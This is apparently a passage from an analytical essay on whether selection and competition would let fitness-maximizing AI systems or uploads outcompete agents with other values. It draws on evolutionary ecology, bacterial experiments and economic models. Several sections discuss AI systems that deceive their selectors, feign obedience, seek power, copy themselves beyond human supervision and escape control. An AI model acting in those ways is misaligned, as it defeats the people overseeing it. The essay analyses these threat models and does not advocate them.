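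Values can put an owner at a disadvantage in other ways. Carlsmith gives the examples of an owner who refuses to lie or steal, and one who has to protect fragile biological humans. These disadvantages would remain even if engineers could direct a machine towards any goal with no loss of performance. An owner who valued growth for its own sake would not have them.

The owner of efficient machines also relies on them to keep serving the owner. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a competitive market in which software determines how each machine divides its output between new machines and goods for people. Efficient software makes just enough machines to replace the old ones and puts the rest of its output into goods. As an invented example, suppose each machine produces three units per round, made up of one replacement machine and two units of goods.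 A slightly altered program that makes 1.1 machines and 1.9 units of goods is worse for consumers. Left unchecked, though, its machines would become almost eleven times as numerous in 25 rounds, while the number of efficient machines stayed the same.

Market prices can stop this if buyers can tell exactly what program each machine runs. The price of self-promoting machines then falls, firms have less reason to use them, and they disappear. But if buyers have only a noisy measure of performance, however accurate, Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient outcome is unstable. A very small alteration gives a machine a small reproductive advantage, but the penalty that prices can impose is even smaller. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The proof covers only market prices, so a regulator or an owner who inspected the software might still catch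 the altered machines.

### Whether competition makes AI systems selfish

Ely and Szentes assume that small errors in the code keep producing altered programs. The AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued more generally in 2023 that natural selection among AI systems will tend to make them selfish. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry and Friederich, 2025) sets out his argument before criticizing it. The argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three because there will be many of them, developers will base new ones on old ones, and some designs will spread more than others.

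He then argued that natural selection usually produces selfish behaviour, even without selfish intentions. Altruism evolves mainly between relatives, or where helpers can expect something in return. Advanced AI systems would not be related to humans and would eventually have little to gain from them. Rival companies and governments would adopt the most effective systems and hand over more and more decisions to them. Hendrycks expected these systems to deceive, seek power and observe only weak moral constraints. All this could happen quickly, since software can go through many generations in the time humans take for one.

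Boudry and Friederich object that the argument uses two different meanings of natural selection. Dog breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions as well as evolution in the wild does, yet breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing. Only blind selection, in which no intelligent agent chooses who reproduces, tends to favour selfishness. They consider AI systems domesticated as long as humans control which ones get copied. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

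Boudry and Friederich do not think market competition makes selection blind. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become safer because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, because it has far more uses than a reactor and its engineers do not fully understand how it works. But they see no reason why this should favour selfishness in particular, since farmers bred crops and animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics.

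But breeders can select only for what they can observe, and an AI system that understood the selection criteria might pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system would want to deceive its selectors only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how selfishness arises. For the process to count as Darwinian, deception and selfishness would also have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against them.

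The two philosophers do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for resources. Boudry's Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise describes Darwinian selection as a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in silicon as well as in carbon. But *The Selfish Machine* adds that AI systems that escaped human control and designed their own successors would probably use foresight, so this would not be blind selection either.

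Bostrom's uploads are feral in this sense because they decide for themselves when to copy. They also have foresight, which could help them keep what they value, but it doesn't stop some lineages from growing faster than others. If one group designs successors that love music and another designs successors that want only to multiply, the second group's successors may end up as most of the population, even though both groups directed their own evolution. Boudry and Friederich are right that selection can't favor such a lineage unless someone creates one, but a single one could be enough.

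### When agents design their successors

Directed design also undermines the expectation that fitness will rise. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, begins with the biological case. In the absence of mutation, a theorem of the statistician R. A. Fisher guarantees that the average fitness of a population never falls. From one generation to the next it rises by

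variance of fitness / mean fitness

Suppose half of a population has fitness 1, so that each member leaves one descendant, and the other half has fitness 3. The mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the mean should rise by the variance divided by the mean, which is a half. After one generation, the fitter type makes up three quarters of the population and the mean is 2.5.

With mutation, the fittest type can lose. Harris describes fitness as a landscape in which a type's inherited traits set its position and its fitness is the height there. Offspring born on a tall, narrow peak soon mutate off it, while those born on a lower, broader peak mostly remain fit. By his formula for two inherited traits, a peak of height 10 whose squared width is twice the variance of the mutations sustains a growth factor of 5 per generation. A peak of height 7 whose squared width is twenty times that variance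 sustains 5.6, so the type on it wins in the long run. Experiments with viruses have supported the prediction that a type on a lower, broader peak can win.

Self-designing AI systems differ more radically from their parents than mutants do, so Harris replaces the landscape with an endlessly branching tree. Each program has a probability of designing each of its possible successors, and no program ever reappears. A program's fitness is the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to its descendants. Fitness need not increase. For example, in a tree with a single branch, each program could design a successor half as fit as itself, giving fitnesses of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on towards zero. Harris points out that even a capable system might design a less fit successor, because a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards later success.

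A quantity that Harris calls the lineage exponent determines the long-run outcome. It is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. To find it, one takes the average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation, starting with the program itself, and then the geometric mean of these averages over an ever longer run of generations. For example, suppose program P has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program Q has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. Their lineages grow from one unit each as follows.

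| Generations elapsed | Size of P's lineage | Size of Q's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 3 | 512 |

P's exponent is 1 and Q's is 2, so Q's lineage takes over even though P was three times as fit at the start. In Harris's terms P's lineage "dies out", meaning that its share of the population tends to zero. But it never shrinks below three units in this example, so it does not go extinct.

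Harris also proves that fitness does converge on the highest reachable value if reachable fitness has an upper limit and a condition he calls η-locking holds. Under η-locking, every program has at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness as the original and whose descendants are all locked copies too. For example, suppose a program of fitness 2 has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing a locked copy and otherwise designs only successors of fitness 1. After one generation there are 0.02 units of locked copies and 1.98 units of everything else. The locked copies then double every generation while the rest stay constant, so after seven more generations the locked copies are the majority.

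These conditions are sufficient, but Harris does not claim that they are necessary. A weaker condition, η-preservation, requires only that each program has at least probability η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. A program could meet it by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor. This does not guarantee convergence, because the copy may design worse programs. But it does keep the long-run geometric mean of the population's fitness at or above η times the highest reachable value. If η is 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness is 10, that lower bound is only 1. If reachable fitness has no upper limit, even locking doesn't prevent unfit programs from reappearing in large numbers.

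Uploads could come close to locking if they could make exact copies that stayed committed to exact copying. But locking preserves whatever fitness a program has, and a fitter program is not necessarily more useful. Harris considers a case in which humans judge which programs deserve resources, and a program's fitness is its real capability plus its skill at deceiving the judges. If capability and deception vary independently, and both conditions for convergence hold, evolution maximizes both. For example, if capability can contribute at most 8 and deception at most 3, the population approaches a fitness of 11, but an honest population with a fitness of 8 would be just as capable.

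This weakens Boudry and Friederich's reply about deception, because no program in the example needs a selfish motive beforehand. Those that happen to impress the judges receive more resources, and so do their successors. But Harris assumes that the judges never learn to see through the deception, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect human designers to do so. He also leaves out communication, strategic interaction and coalitions, and his programs cannot change how they design successors when a rival lineage starts to overtake them.

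## Whether two types of agent occupy the same niche

A more efficient type poses little threat to a less efficient one that depends on different resources. Ugo Bardi's essay *The Limits to AIs* gives the example of chimpanzees, which still survive in African forests because humans don't want to live in the trees. Bostrom's eudaemonic agents are in danger only if premise 2 is true and both types depend on the same limited niche. Many niches overlap in part, so ecologists also ask how much overlap two species can have and still coexist. Hardin wrote as if two niches were either the same or different.

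### Measuring the overlap

The ecologist Peter Chesson, in *Ecological Niches and Diversity Maintenance*, answers this with a model by Robert MacArthur, in which several species eat foods that grow back. The overlap between two species, ρ (rho), is 0 if they share no food and 1 if they eat every food in the same proportions. It makes no difference if one of them eats twice as much of everything. When the foods are equally nourishing and grow back equally well, the formula is

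ρ = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / √((a₁² + a₂² + …) × (b₁² + b₂² + …))

Here a₁ is the rate at which a member of species A eats the first food when that food is at its natural maximum, b₁ is the same rate for species B, and so on.

Suppose an individual of species A eats 2 units of seeds and 1 of fruit a day when both foods are at their maximum, while one of species B eats 1 of seeds and 2 of fruit. The overlap is (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/√(5 × 5), or 0.8. Both species find proportionally less of each food as it gets scarcer. Each individual of A needs 1 unit of food a day to replace itself. Alone, A multiplies until seeds fall to 20 per cent of their maximum and fruit to 60 per cent, because each individual then gets 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1 unit.

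If a few members of B arrive at this point, each gets 1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.4 units. If B needs 1.3 units a day, it multiplies until it makes up 13.5 per cent of the combined population. If it needs 1.5, it dies out. B is the less efficient species in both cases, since it can gather no more than A and needs more to live.

Chesson's condition for coexistence covers such cases in general. He measures a species' fitness, κ (kappa), by taking the most it could harvest, subtracting what it needs to maintain itself, and dividing by how sensitive its growth is to changes in the food supply. Two species can coexist if

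ρ < κ_A/κ_B < 1/ρ

A and B are equally sensitive, so the ratio of A's fitness to B's is (3 − 1)/(3 − 1.3) = 1.18 when B needs 1.3 units and (3 − 1)/(3 − 1.5) = 1.33 when it needs 1.5. With an overlap of 0.8, the upper limit for coexistence is 1.25, so B survives in the first case and is excluded in the second. At an overlap of 0.99, an advantage of slightly more than 1 per cent would exclude B. At an overlap of 1, any advantage does, as in the chemostat.

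The efficiency gap and the niche overlap in Bostrom's argument therefore have to be judged together. If the niches overlap only partly, eudaemonic agents could survive a small gap but not a large one, and Bostrom doesn't say how large either the gap or the overlap is. Changing one can also change the other. What a species needs to maintain itself affects only fitness (κ), but its consumption rates affect both fitness and niche overlap (ρ), so a species that changes its diet to reduce overlap may also change its fitness.

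Two species can share predators as well as food. Chesson stresses that they can harm each other this way, since more prey of one kind feeds more predators, which then eat more of the other kind. But a predator that mainly attacks the stronger competitor can save the weaker one, because the stronger species then has to eat more to replace the members it loses, which lowers its κ. A tax that fell mainly on fitness-maximizers would work in much the same way.

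### The paradox of the plankton

The best-known case against the exclusion principle is that of phytoplankton in open water, the drifting organisms that live on light and dissolved minerals. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species of them can share a small volume of stirred water. Most need the same substances, which are so scarce in summer that competition should be severe. According to the principle, only one species should be left.

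Hutchinson's main explanation compares the time a species would need to replace its competitor under constant conditions with the time until the season changes significantly. Bacteria in a laboratory breed so fast that one species replaces the other before conditions change. Birds and mammals live for years, so their competition continues through many seasons, and each competitor has to be adapted to all of them. Plankton breed over days or weeks, so by the time one species is close to winning, the water has become warmer or colder and may favour another. Hutchinson remarked that the principle's great proponents had worked in laboratories or with vertebrates in the field, whereas its major critics had mostly studied insects, which can also breed at intermediate speeds.

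Hutchinson's scheme considers only how fast a population multiplies relative to how fast its surroundings change. Uploads might therefore not belong with the bacteria even if they doubled in number every day, because their surroundings would include prices and technologies, which might change just as quickly.

Hutchinson admitted that changing seasons don't fully explain how competing species coexist. If the advantage kept passing from one species to another, some species should disappear by chance during their bad periods. Yet sediments from Linsley Pond in Connecticut show that the same dominant diatoms, which are algae with glassy shells, lived there together for very long periods. He didn't think it reasonable that new colonists had re-established each species every time it died out.

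Hutchinson also looked for ways in which species could coexist permanently. Some plankton cannot make certain vitamins and have to absorb them from the water. Such a species may be more efficient in general but depend on vitamins that a less efficient species releases. If it drove the other species out, it would lose its supply, so the two can settle into a stable mixture. He was reasonably certain that this happens in nature, but doubted that such relationships could keep tens of species together.

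He also suggested that some lake species may live mainly on the bottom near the shore and only spread into open water at times. They could lose the competition in open water every year without dying out. A type of agent might likewise keep reappearing in markets where it always loses, if it could survive elsewhere.

### Living on waste

One type of plankton makes Hutchinson's vitamins and another uses them, so nobody has to supply them from outside. Later experiments with bacteria showed how easily such resources arise. According to *Disruption of cross-feeding interactions by invading taxa can cause invasional meltdown*, a single strain of *E. coli* growing on glucose eventually gives rise to a second type that can live on acetate, a waste product of the first. Both types coexist, even though the experimenter supplies only glucose. Biologists call this use of another type's products cross-feeding.

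The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli*. According to *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*, they have passed through 75,000 generations in a simple, well-controlled environment. *Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes the routine. Every morning, the experimenters move about 1 per cent of each population into fresh medium with a small amount of glucose. The bacteria use up the glucose as they multiply about a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations.

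Two types of cell emerged under this regime, one forming large colonies on a plate and the other small ones. They coexisted for more than 14,000 generations, or about six years at this rate. Both kept evolving during that time, and no third type arose that could replace them. One might have expected a single best type to take over each flask, since the regime appears to favour cells that start growing quickly and then grow fast.

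Good, McDonald and colleagues (2017), in *The Dynamics of Molecular Evolution Over 60,000 Generations*, sequenced DNA from all twelve populations every 500 generations. *Correlated Allele Frequency Changes Reveal Clonal Structure and Selection* recounts that in some of them, separate lineages persisted side by side for more than 10,000 generations. New mutations kept arising and taking over within each lineage during that time. Slow exclusion of one lineage by another would not easily explain why mutations could sweep through one lineage so much faster than through the whole population, so the lineages more likely had different ecological roles. In at least one population, each of the two lineages does better when it is rare, which would protect both from extinction.

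Shorter experiments could easily miss this. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* estimates that a new lineage of this kind takes about 16,000 generations on average to emerge in Lenski's populations, and reports none in its own experiments, the longest of which lasted about 3,000 generations. Lenski's design also differs from a chemostat, because glucose is plentiful after each daily transfer and later runs out. Types could coexist by specializing in different parts of this cycle, with or without cross-feeding.

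Natural communities give more direct evidence about waste. Microbiologists collected bacteria from twelve samples of soil and leaves, each containing between 110 and 1,290 distinguishable types. They grew the bacteria with glucose as the only source of carbon and moved 1 part in 125 to fresh medium every 48 hours. After twelve transfers, or about 84 generations, every community still contained between 4 and 17 types. With citrate or leucine instead of glucose, up to 22 types remained. Most communities had stopped changing by about the sixtieth generation, so the surviving types were probably not just dying out slowly, although 84 generations is very short compared with Lenski's 75,000.

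The microbiologists then isolated members of the four most common groups in one of the glucose communities. They grew each one alone until it had used up the glucose, filtered out the cells, and gave the leftover liquid to the others. Each of the four could live on the waste of any other. In a further test, 95 communities used up their glucose within 24 hours. Most kept growing on the waste, and on average the communities grew about a quarter as much after the glucose ran out as they had before. Many species also coexisted in a computer model when they released waste, but when they released none, the one that consumed the supplied nutrient fastest excluded all the others.

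The nutrient also determined which families of bacteria would do well, but often not which species. Eight cultures started from the same soil or leaf sample usually ended with the same families in similar proportions, but the species within a family often differed between cultures. Similarly, if we knew which resources a society depends on, we might be able to predict what roles it will contain but not who will fill them.

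*Diverse Microbial Communities Assemble on Both Recalcitrant and Labile Carbon Sources* reports diverse communities on both hard-to-digest and easily digested carbon sources, and lists cross-feeding among the recent answers to Hutchinson's paradox. In September 2026, Sulheim, Teixeira and colleagues reported in *Cross-feeding enables robust coexistence between four bacterial species* that the same four species coexisted in 31 environments, each with only one or two carbon sources. They tested and ruled out other explanations, and concluded that cross-feeding and niche division kept the species together.

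These results don't contradict the exclusion theorem, because the theorem is about competition for a single resource and the bacteria end up living on several. But they show that counting the resources supplied from outside is not a reliable way to count niches. Even if sunlight were the only resource supplied from outside, a world could support many types of agent if some of them lived on what others made or discarded.

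Each user takes some of the energy and leaves less for the next, which is why growth on the waste was smaller than growth on the glucose. A type that wins by being fast and wasteful, like the fermenting yeast, therefore leaves more for others than a thrifty one does. A type that lives on waste also risks losing its supply if the first type learns to use the waste itself, as a population of capable engineers presumably would whenever it was worthwhile.

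### What the agents would compete for

Bostrom worries only about rivals that shrink the total size of the niches open to eudaemonic agents, because these agents could move from one niche to another. He adds that other agents, such as robots that own property but feel nothing, might increase total resources enough to leave eudaemonic agents better off.

Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future*, an opinion article, argues that humans and machines could live apart, because machines don't need the oxygen and organic food that humans do. Machines might mine the outer planets, gather the sun's energy in space and leave the Earth to humans. New niches also don't have to destroy old ones. Bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, and some now live in animals' guts.

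The same article describes how competition could still go badly. It imagines two states run by AI, in which humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its citizens' pleasures. The other devotes less to its humans and more to acquiring resources and developing technology, so it becomes stronger and might take over the first. It might eventually dispense with its own humans too. The humans' need for oxygen doesn't protect them in this story, because meeting their needs takes resources that the state could use to compete.

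In a speculative essay written with the AI system Claude, Bardi describes the conflict over resources as a competition for land, because AI systems would get their electricity from solar panels and humans get their food from farms. In the extreme case, panels cover the whole Earth and nothing biological survives. He expects a milder outcome, which he compares to a treeline. Trees usually outcompete grass for sunlight, but they can't live above a certain height on a mountain, so grass grows there without them.

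Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the Earth's ice-free land, including tropical forests and cloudy coasts, is poor for solar panels but decent for people. Space is better for panels than anywhere on the ground, because sunlight there delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre without interruption, compared with an average of about 200 at the best places on Earth. He therefore expects AI systems to move mostly into space, though they might keep some mines and panels on Earth.

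The comparison with a treeline is weaker than it looks, because a solar panel under cloud still produces some power, whereas a tree above the treeline dies. Bardi concedes that AI systems could cover cloudy land. A population that copies itself whenever it has the resources would fill the better places first, the deserts and nearby orbits, and then spread to the cloudy coasts.

Moving into space does not remove the overlap either. Bardi mentions the physicist Freeman Dyson's idea of surrounding a star with structures that capture its light. If such structures around the Sun caught all its light, the Earth would go dark. Their owners could leave a gap for the Earth by giving up less than a billionth of the Sun's output, and a friendly or indifferent owner might easily do so. A strict fitness-maximizer, as Bostrom defines it, would leave the gap only if it got something in return or somebody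 forced it to.

Only biological humans need oxygen and food. Both types in Bostrom's scenarios may be uploads, and a eudaemonic upload would run on the same processors and electricity as an upload that only wants to multiply, so the resources they consume would overlap almost completely. Any difference in their niches would have to come from the work they do and what others will pay for it.

### Trade between unequal workers

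The principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain trade between countries, gives economists a reason to think that a worker who is worse at everything can still earn a living. Suppose two kinds of upload make computer chips and do repairs, and in a day one upload of each kind can do the following.

| | Chips, if it only makes chips | Repairs, if it only does repairs |
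|---|---|---|
| Fitness-maximizer | 10 | 5 |
| Eudaemonic agent | 1 | 4 |

The fitness-maximizer is better at both making chips and doing repairs. But it could make two chips in the time it takes to do one repair, whereas the eudaemonic agent could make only a quarter of a chip in the time it takes to do one. Suppose they agree on a price of one chip per repair. The eudaemonic agent spends the day on repairs and earns four chips, when it could have made only one by itself. The fitness-maximizer gets four repairs for four chips, when doing them itself would have meant making eight fewer chips. Both are better off, so the fitness-maximizer has a reason to want the eudaemonic agent around.

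This reasoning compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both workers exist and can keep themselves alive. That was reasonable for Ricardo's countries, since England could not quickly turn Portugal's farmland into food for more English workers, but not for uploads, which need electricity and can be copied. Suppose one unit of energy runs either kind of upload for a day. With that unit, the eudaemonic agent produces four chips' worth of repairs and a fitness-maximizer produces ten chips.

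While energy costs three chips a unit, the eudaemonic agent makes a profit of one chip and every copy of the fitness-maximizer makes seven. The fitness-maximizers therefore keep copying themselves and buying more energy. If no new supply appears, they bid the price up towards ten chips, and the eudaemonic agent can't pay once the price passes four.

A higher price for repairs wouldn't save the eudaemonic agent. Fitness-maximizers would never pay more than two chips for a repair, since above that price they would do their own. At two chips, the eudaemonic agent would earn eight a day, less than the ten it would need. Its comparative advantage is unchanged, and trade would still benefit both sides if the agent were alive, but another fitness-maximizer now uses its energy.

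To survive by working, a type has to do at least one thing better than its rivals per unit of the scarce resource. Suppose the eudaemonic agent could do six repairs a day instead of four. At two chips each, it would earn twelve chips, pay ten for energy and have two left. Its numbers would then grow until they brought the price of a repair down to about 1.67 chips, where it would break even, as a species does in Chesson's model when it gathers one food better than its rival does. It would still be far worse at making chips, but this would no longer threaten its survival.

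The gains from exchange that economists describe have a counterpart among bacteria. *Fitness and Productivity Increase with Ecotypic Diversity among Escherichia coli Strains* mentions experiments with engineered *E. coli* in which one type broke down glucose and others lived on what it released, and this division of labour raised total productivity. But higher total productivity doesn't guarantee that each type will survive. A new type that could do both jobs with less food would displace the specialists, even though they had benefited from each other.

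The same condition applies to Bostrom's prediction that unlimited copying would push incomes down to about subsistence level, because the outcome depends on whose subsistence level that is. If the fitness-maximizers can live on less, wages can fall to a level that keeps them running but leaves eudaemonic agents with too little. The lowest wage on which a type can replace itself corresponds to R* in the chemostat. Eudaemonic agents could escape this by living on property instead of work, or by selling something that only they can supply. For example, customers might insist on a conscious musician. But those customers need incomes too, and a population of pure fitness-maximizers would include no such customers.

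Biological humans face a harder version of the problem, because they take up so much land. A person needs about 100 watts of food energy. Crops typically store about 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them, so even if people could eat the whole plant, feeding one person would take about 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels with 20 per cent efficiency would turn the same sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity. Bardi points out that biological brains need much less energy than silicon, which is an advantage if one counts only the brain. But a landowner who cared only about income would rent the field to a person only if the person's work was worth more than what machines could do with 2,000 watts.

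## Shrinking to a small share and going extinct

According to premise 4 of the argument, the less efficient type falls to zero. But a type can lose a competition without dying out, and Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which rivals can outcompete it. In the first, the fitness-maximizers gradually acquire what the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents have nothing left to live on and go extinct. In the second, the eudaemonic agents survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and of the wealth keep shrinking.

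Bostrom thinks the second outcome would also be a disaster. He compares the fitness-maximizers to a fire that burns up space, sunlight and matter which eudaemonic agents would have used for something more meaningful. The loss is one of opportunity, so its size depends on how much the eudaemonic agents would have acquired by themselves and on whether what their rivals do has any value. Zvi Mowshowitz doesn't mind this kind of loss. In *Dos Capital*, he writes that he would gladly accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies. He is thinking about how well a person lives, while Bostrom is thinking about how much good the future contains, so they don't necessarily disagree. However, premise 4 requires extinction, which happens only in the first outcome.

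### Shares and totals

Suppose the two types start with equal holdings and grow continuously, the fitness-maximizers at 5 per cent a year and the eudaemonic agents at 4 per cent. The table shows the results for the eudaemonic agents. The third column shows their holdings if the total grows, and the last column shows what they would hold with the same shares of a fixed total.

| Years | Share of the total | Holdings if both types grow (start = 1) | Holdings if the total is fixed (start = 1) |
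|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 27% | 55 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 485 million | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 0.00009 |

After 500 years, the eudaemonic agents have either become 485 million times richer or lost almost 99 per cent of their wealth, and their share of the total is the same in both cases. We therefore can't tell from a falling share whether a type is going extinct.

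Growth at these rates can't last, at least for holdings measured in energy. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives off about 19 trillion times as much. At 5 per cent a year, a civilization would need the Sun's whole output in just over 600 years. After that it would have to spread to other stars, and by Bostrom's estimate its resources could then grow only with the square of the time elapsed. Its growth rate would fall to 1 per cent a year after 200 years and 0.1 per cent after 2,000. If the fitness-maximizers kept growing one percentage point a year faster than the eudaemonic agents, the eudaemonic agents' holdings would start to shrink in absolute terms about 200 years into this expansion.

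But the gap may not persist once growth stops. While there is unclaimed territory, the faster type pulls ahead by claiming more of it. Once all the territory is claimed, it can gain only what the slower type gives up. Hardin's savings bank and the chemostat led to exclusion because each kept taking something from every competitor. If nothing takes holdings from the eudaemonic agents, their share stops falling. If growth in the example had ended after 600 years, they would have permanently kept about a quarter of one per cent of everything.

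### Chance and minimum size

A small remnant is more likely than a large population to die out by chance. Suppose that each member of a type leaves a random number of successors, following a Poisson distribution with an average of one per generation. A remnant of 100 has about a one in seven chance of dying out within 100 generations, and about a four in five chance within 1,000. For a population of 10,000, the chance of dying out within 1,000 generations is less than one in a hundred million. Because this risk depends on the number of members, a type with a tiny share of an enormous population could still be safe.

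Uploads would also go through fewer generations. Bostrom notes that they don't age, and that backup copies kept in scattered places should make accidental death very rare. Backups offer less protection against something that affects every copy at once, such as a war or a shared flaw.

Some needs don't shrink with the population. A type may need a chip factory, a power supply and a way of settling disputes, and none of these works at a hundredth of its size. If the eudaemonic agents in the example needed at least 1 per cent of their original holdings to keep going, they would fail after about 530 years with a fixed total, but would never come near that limit if the total kept growing.

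Other needs grow as rivals get richer. Suppose the eudaemonic agents could deter an attack only while they held at least 5 per cent of all resources. They would fall below that level after 294 years, even though they would by then be about 130,000 times richer than at the start. A shrinking share can then lead to extinction even in a growing economy. The same could happen if they had to buy energy in a market where richer agents set the price.

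### What secure property changes

Suppose nobody steals or attacks. Bostrom says in a footnote that strict enforcement of property rights might limit the destruction to resources that the eudaemonic agents never owned. Those agents might even claim some new territory, although the more efficient fitness-maximizers would eventually have reached all of it first.

Owners whose property is secure can still lose all of it if they spend too much. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, Becker (1980) modelled households that all work and save but differ in patience. Suppose one household needs an interest rate of 4 per cent to keep its savings constant, and the others need 5 per cent. While capital is scarce, the interest rate is high and every household saves. The rate falls as capital accumulates, and once it drops below 5 per cent, the less patient households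 start to spend their savings while the most patient one keeps saving. The economy settles at 4 per cent, with the most patient household owning all the capital and the others living on their wages.

The households without capital survive because they earn wages and, in Becker's model, can't borrow against future wages. If they could, the less patient ones would borrow to spend more now, and in the long run almost everything they earned would go to the patient household.

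Without wages, all income comes from capital, so a household that has spent its capital cannot start again. How its wealth changes before then depends on the return. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes the standard result that, under a constant interest rate, households split into two classes, one whose wealth falls to zero or to subsistence level and one whose wealth grows without limit. Suppose three households each spend a fixed share of their wealth at the start of every year and earn a return on the rest.

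| Part of wealth spent each year | Change in wealth at a 10% return | Change in wealth at a 4.2% return |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | +5.6% | 0 |
| 8% | +1.2% | −4.1% |
| 12% | −3.2% | −8.3% |

At a 10 per cent return, the household that spends 8 per cent of its wealth each year still grows richer, though it falls behind the thriftiest one. If growth ends and the return drops to 4.2 per cent, spending at the same rate halves its wealth about every seventeen years. A eudaemonic agent could therefore prosper for centuries and later be ruined, even if no one stole from it. It could also foresee this and delay its pleasures to keep up.

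Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to lead to a world much like this. They argue that capital accumulation currently limits itself. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so extra capital lowers interest rates and raises wages. Once robots can do all the work, extra robots are useful without extra workers, and this limit disappears. Nearly everything then goes to whoever starts out richest, saves the most, invests for long-run growth and can commit to continuing to do so. A family that squandered its fortune could almost never recover. Many people would have no fortune to begin with, since about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

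Trammell and Patel don't expect those with the most children to inherit the world. Similarly, if one of Bostrom's uploads makes a thousand copies without earning more, it only divides its property among them, and its type becomes more numerous but no wealthier. Trammell and Patel add that the fastest breeders could inherit the future if governments permanently capped inequality. Bostrom makes the related point that a programme guaranteeing every upload a minimum income while allowing unlimited copying would soon go bankrupt. So a policy that pays each agent a share could protect the eudaemonic agents only if it also limited copying.

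### Which traders survive

Differences in patience are only one reason why some owners disappear. Economists have long debated whether markets also drive out people with false beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied complete markets, in which traders can buy a payment for any possible future event. They proved that a trader's survival in these markets depends only on patience and the accuracy of the trader's beliefs, and not on tastes or attitudes to risk.

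In a related draft, *The Market Organism*, they combine the two factors in a single number, which they call the survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the trader's discount factor, the weight given to consumption one period from now compared with consumption today. The term I measures how far the trader's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero if they are correct. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes, meaning that their consumption tends to zero.

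For example, suppose it rains in half of all periods. One trader knows this, but another believes the figure is 60 per cent. The second trader pays too much for assets that pay out when it rains and too little for those that pay out when it is dry. By the formula, I is about 0.020. If the two are equally patient and have logarithmic utility, the mistaken trader's wealth falls by about 2 per cent per period relative to the other's, and halves about every 34 periods. But the mistaken trader can survive by being more patient. If that trader has a β of 0.98 and the well-informed one has 0.95, their indices are about −0.041 and −0.051, and the well-informed trader vanishes.

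Under this formula, a eudaemonic agent that is as patient and as well informed as its rivals survives, even if it spends its money on music. It is at a disadvantage only if it prefers to have its pleasures soon. However, a true fitness-maximizer would reinvest everything, so any agent that discounted the future would be less patient than the maximizer.

The theorem has conditions that limit what it can show about extinction:

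- The total to be shared out in each period must stay below a fixed limit. Blume and Easley say that their conclusions still hold if this limit grows slowly but may fail if it grows fast. A trader whose share is vanishing can then go on consuming as much as before.
- Traders who vanish do not die. Every trader goes on receiving some income in every period, but those who vanish have already sold nearly all of it in advance. An agent with a minimum cost of living could not let its consumption shrink towards zero and stay alive.
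- The markets must be complete. Where they are incomplete, the result can fail and attitudes to risk can decide who survives, so even impatient traders with false beliefs sometimes last.

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody can insure against every event or sell an entire lifetime's earnings in advance. Laws against debt bondage deliberately keep them incomplete. The model's pressure against impatient types therefore need not drive them to extinction in real markets.

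Even if many people wanted eudaemonic agents to survive, they might not pay for it. Bostrom argues that the agents' survival is a public good: it benefits everyone who cares about it, whether or not they contribute. If a million people want this, each can see that a single contribution makes almost no difference, and spends the money on something else. The agents could then go extinct even though nobody took anything from them and all million people would have preferred a joint fund.

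### Whether owners keep what they own

All of this assumes secure property, which Bostrom doubts would last. He describes open robbery, through a coup or a long series of small assaults, and a quieter kind in which the richer type influences governments to pass laws in its favour. The quieter kind would not look like a breach of property rights. The doubts are greatest for owners whose labour is worth nothing, because the stronger side loses little by ruining them.

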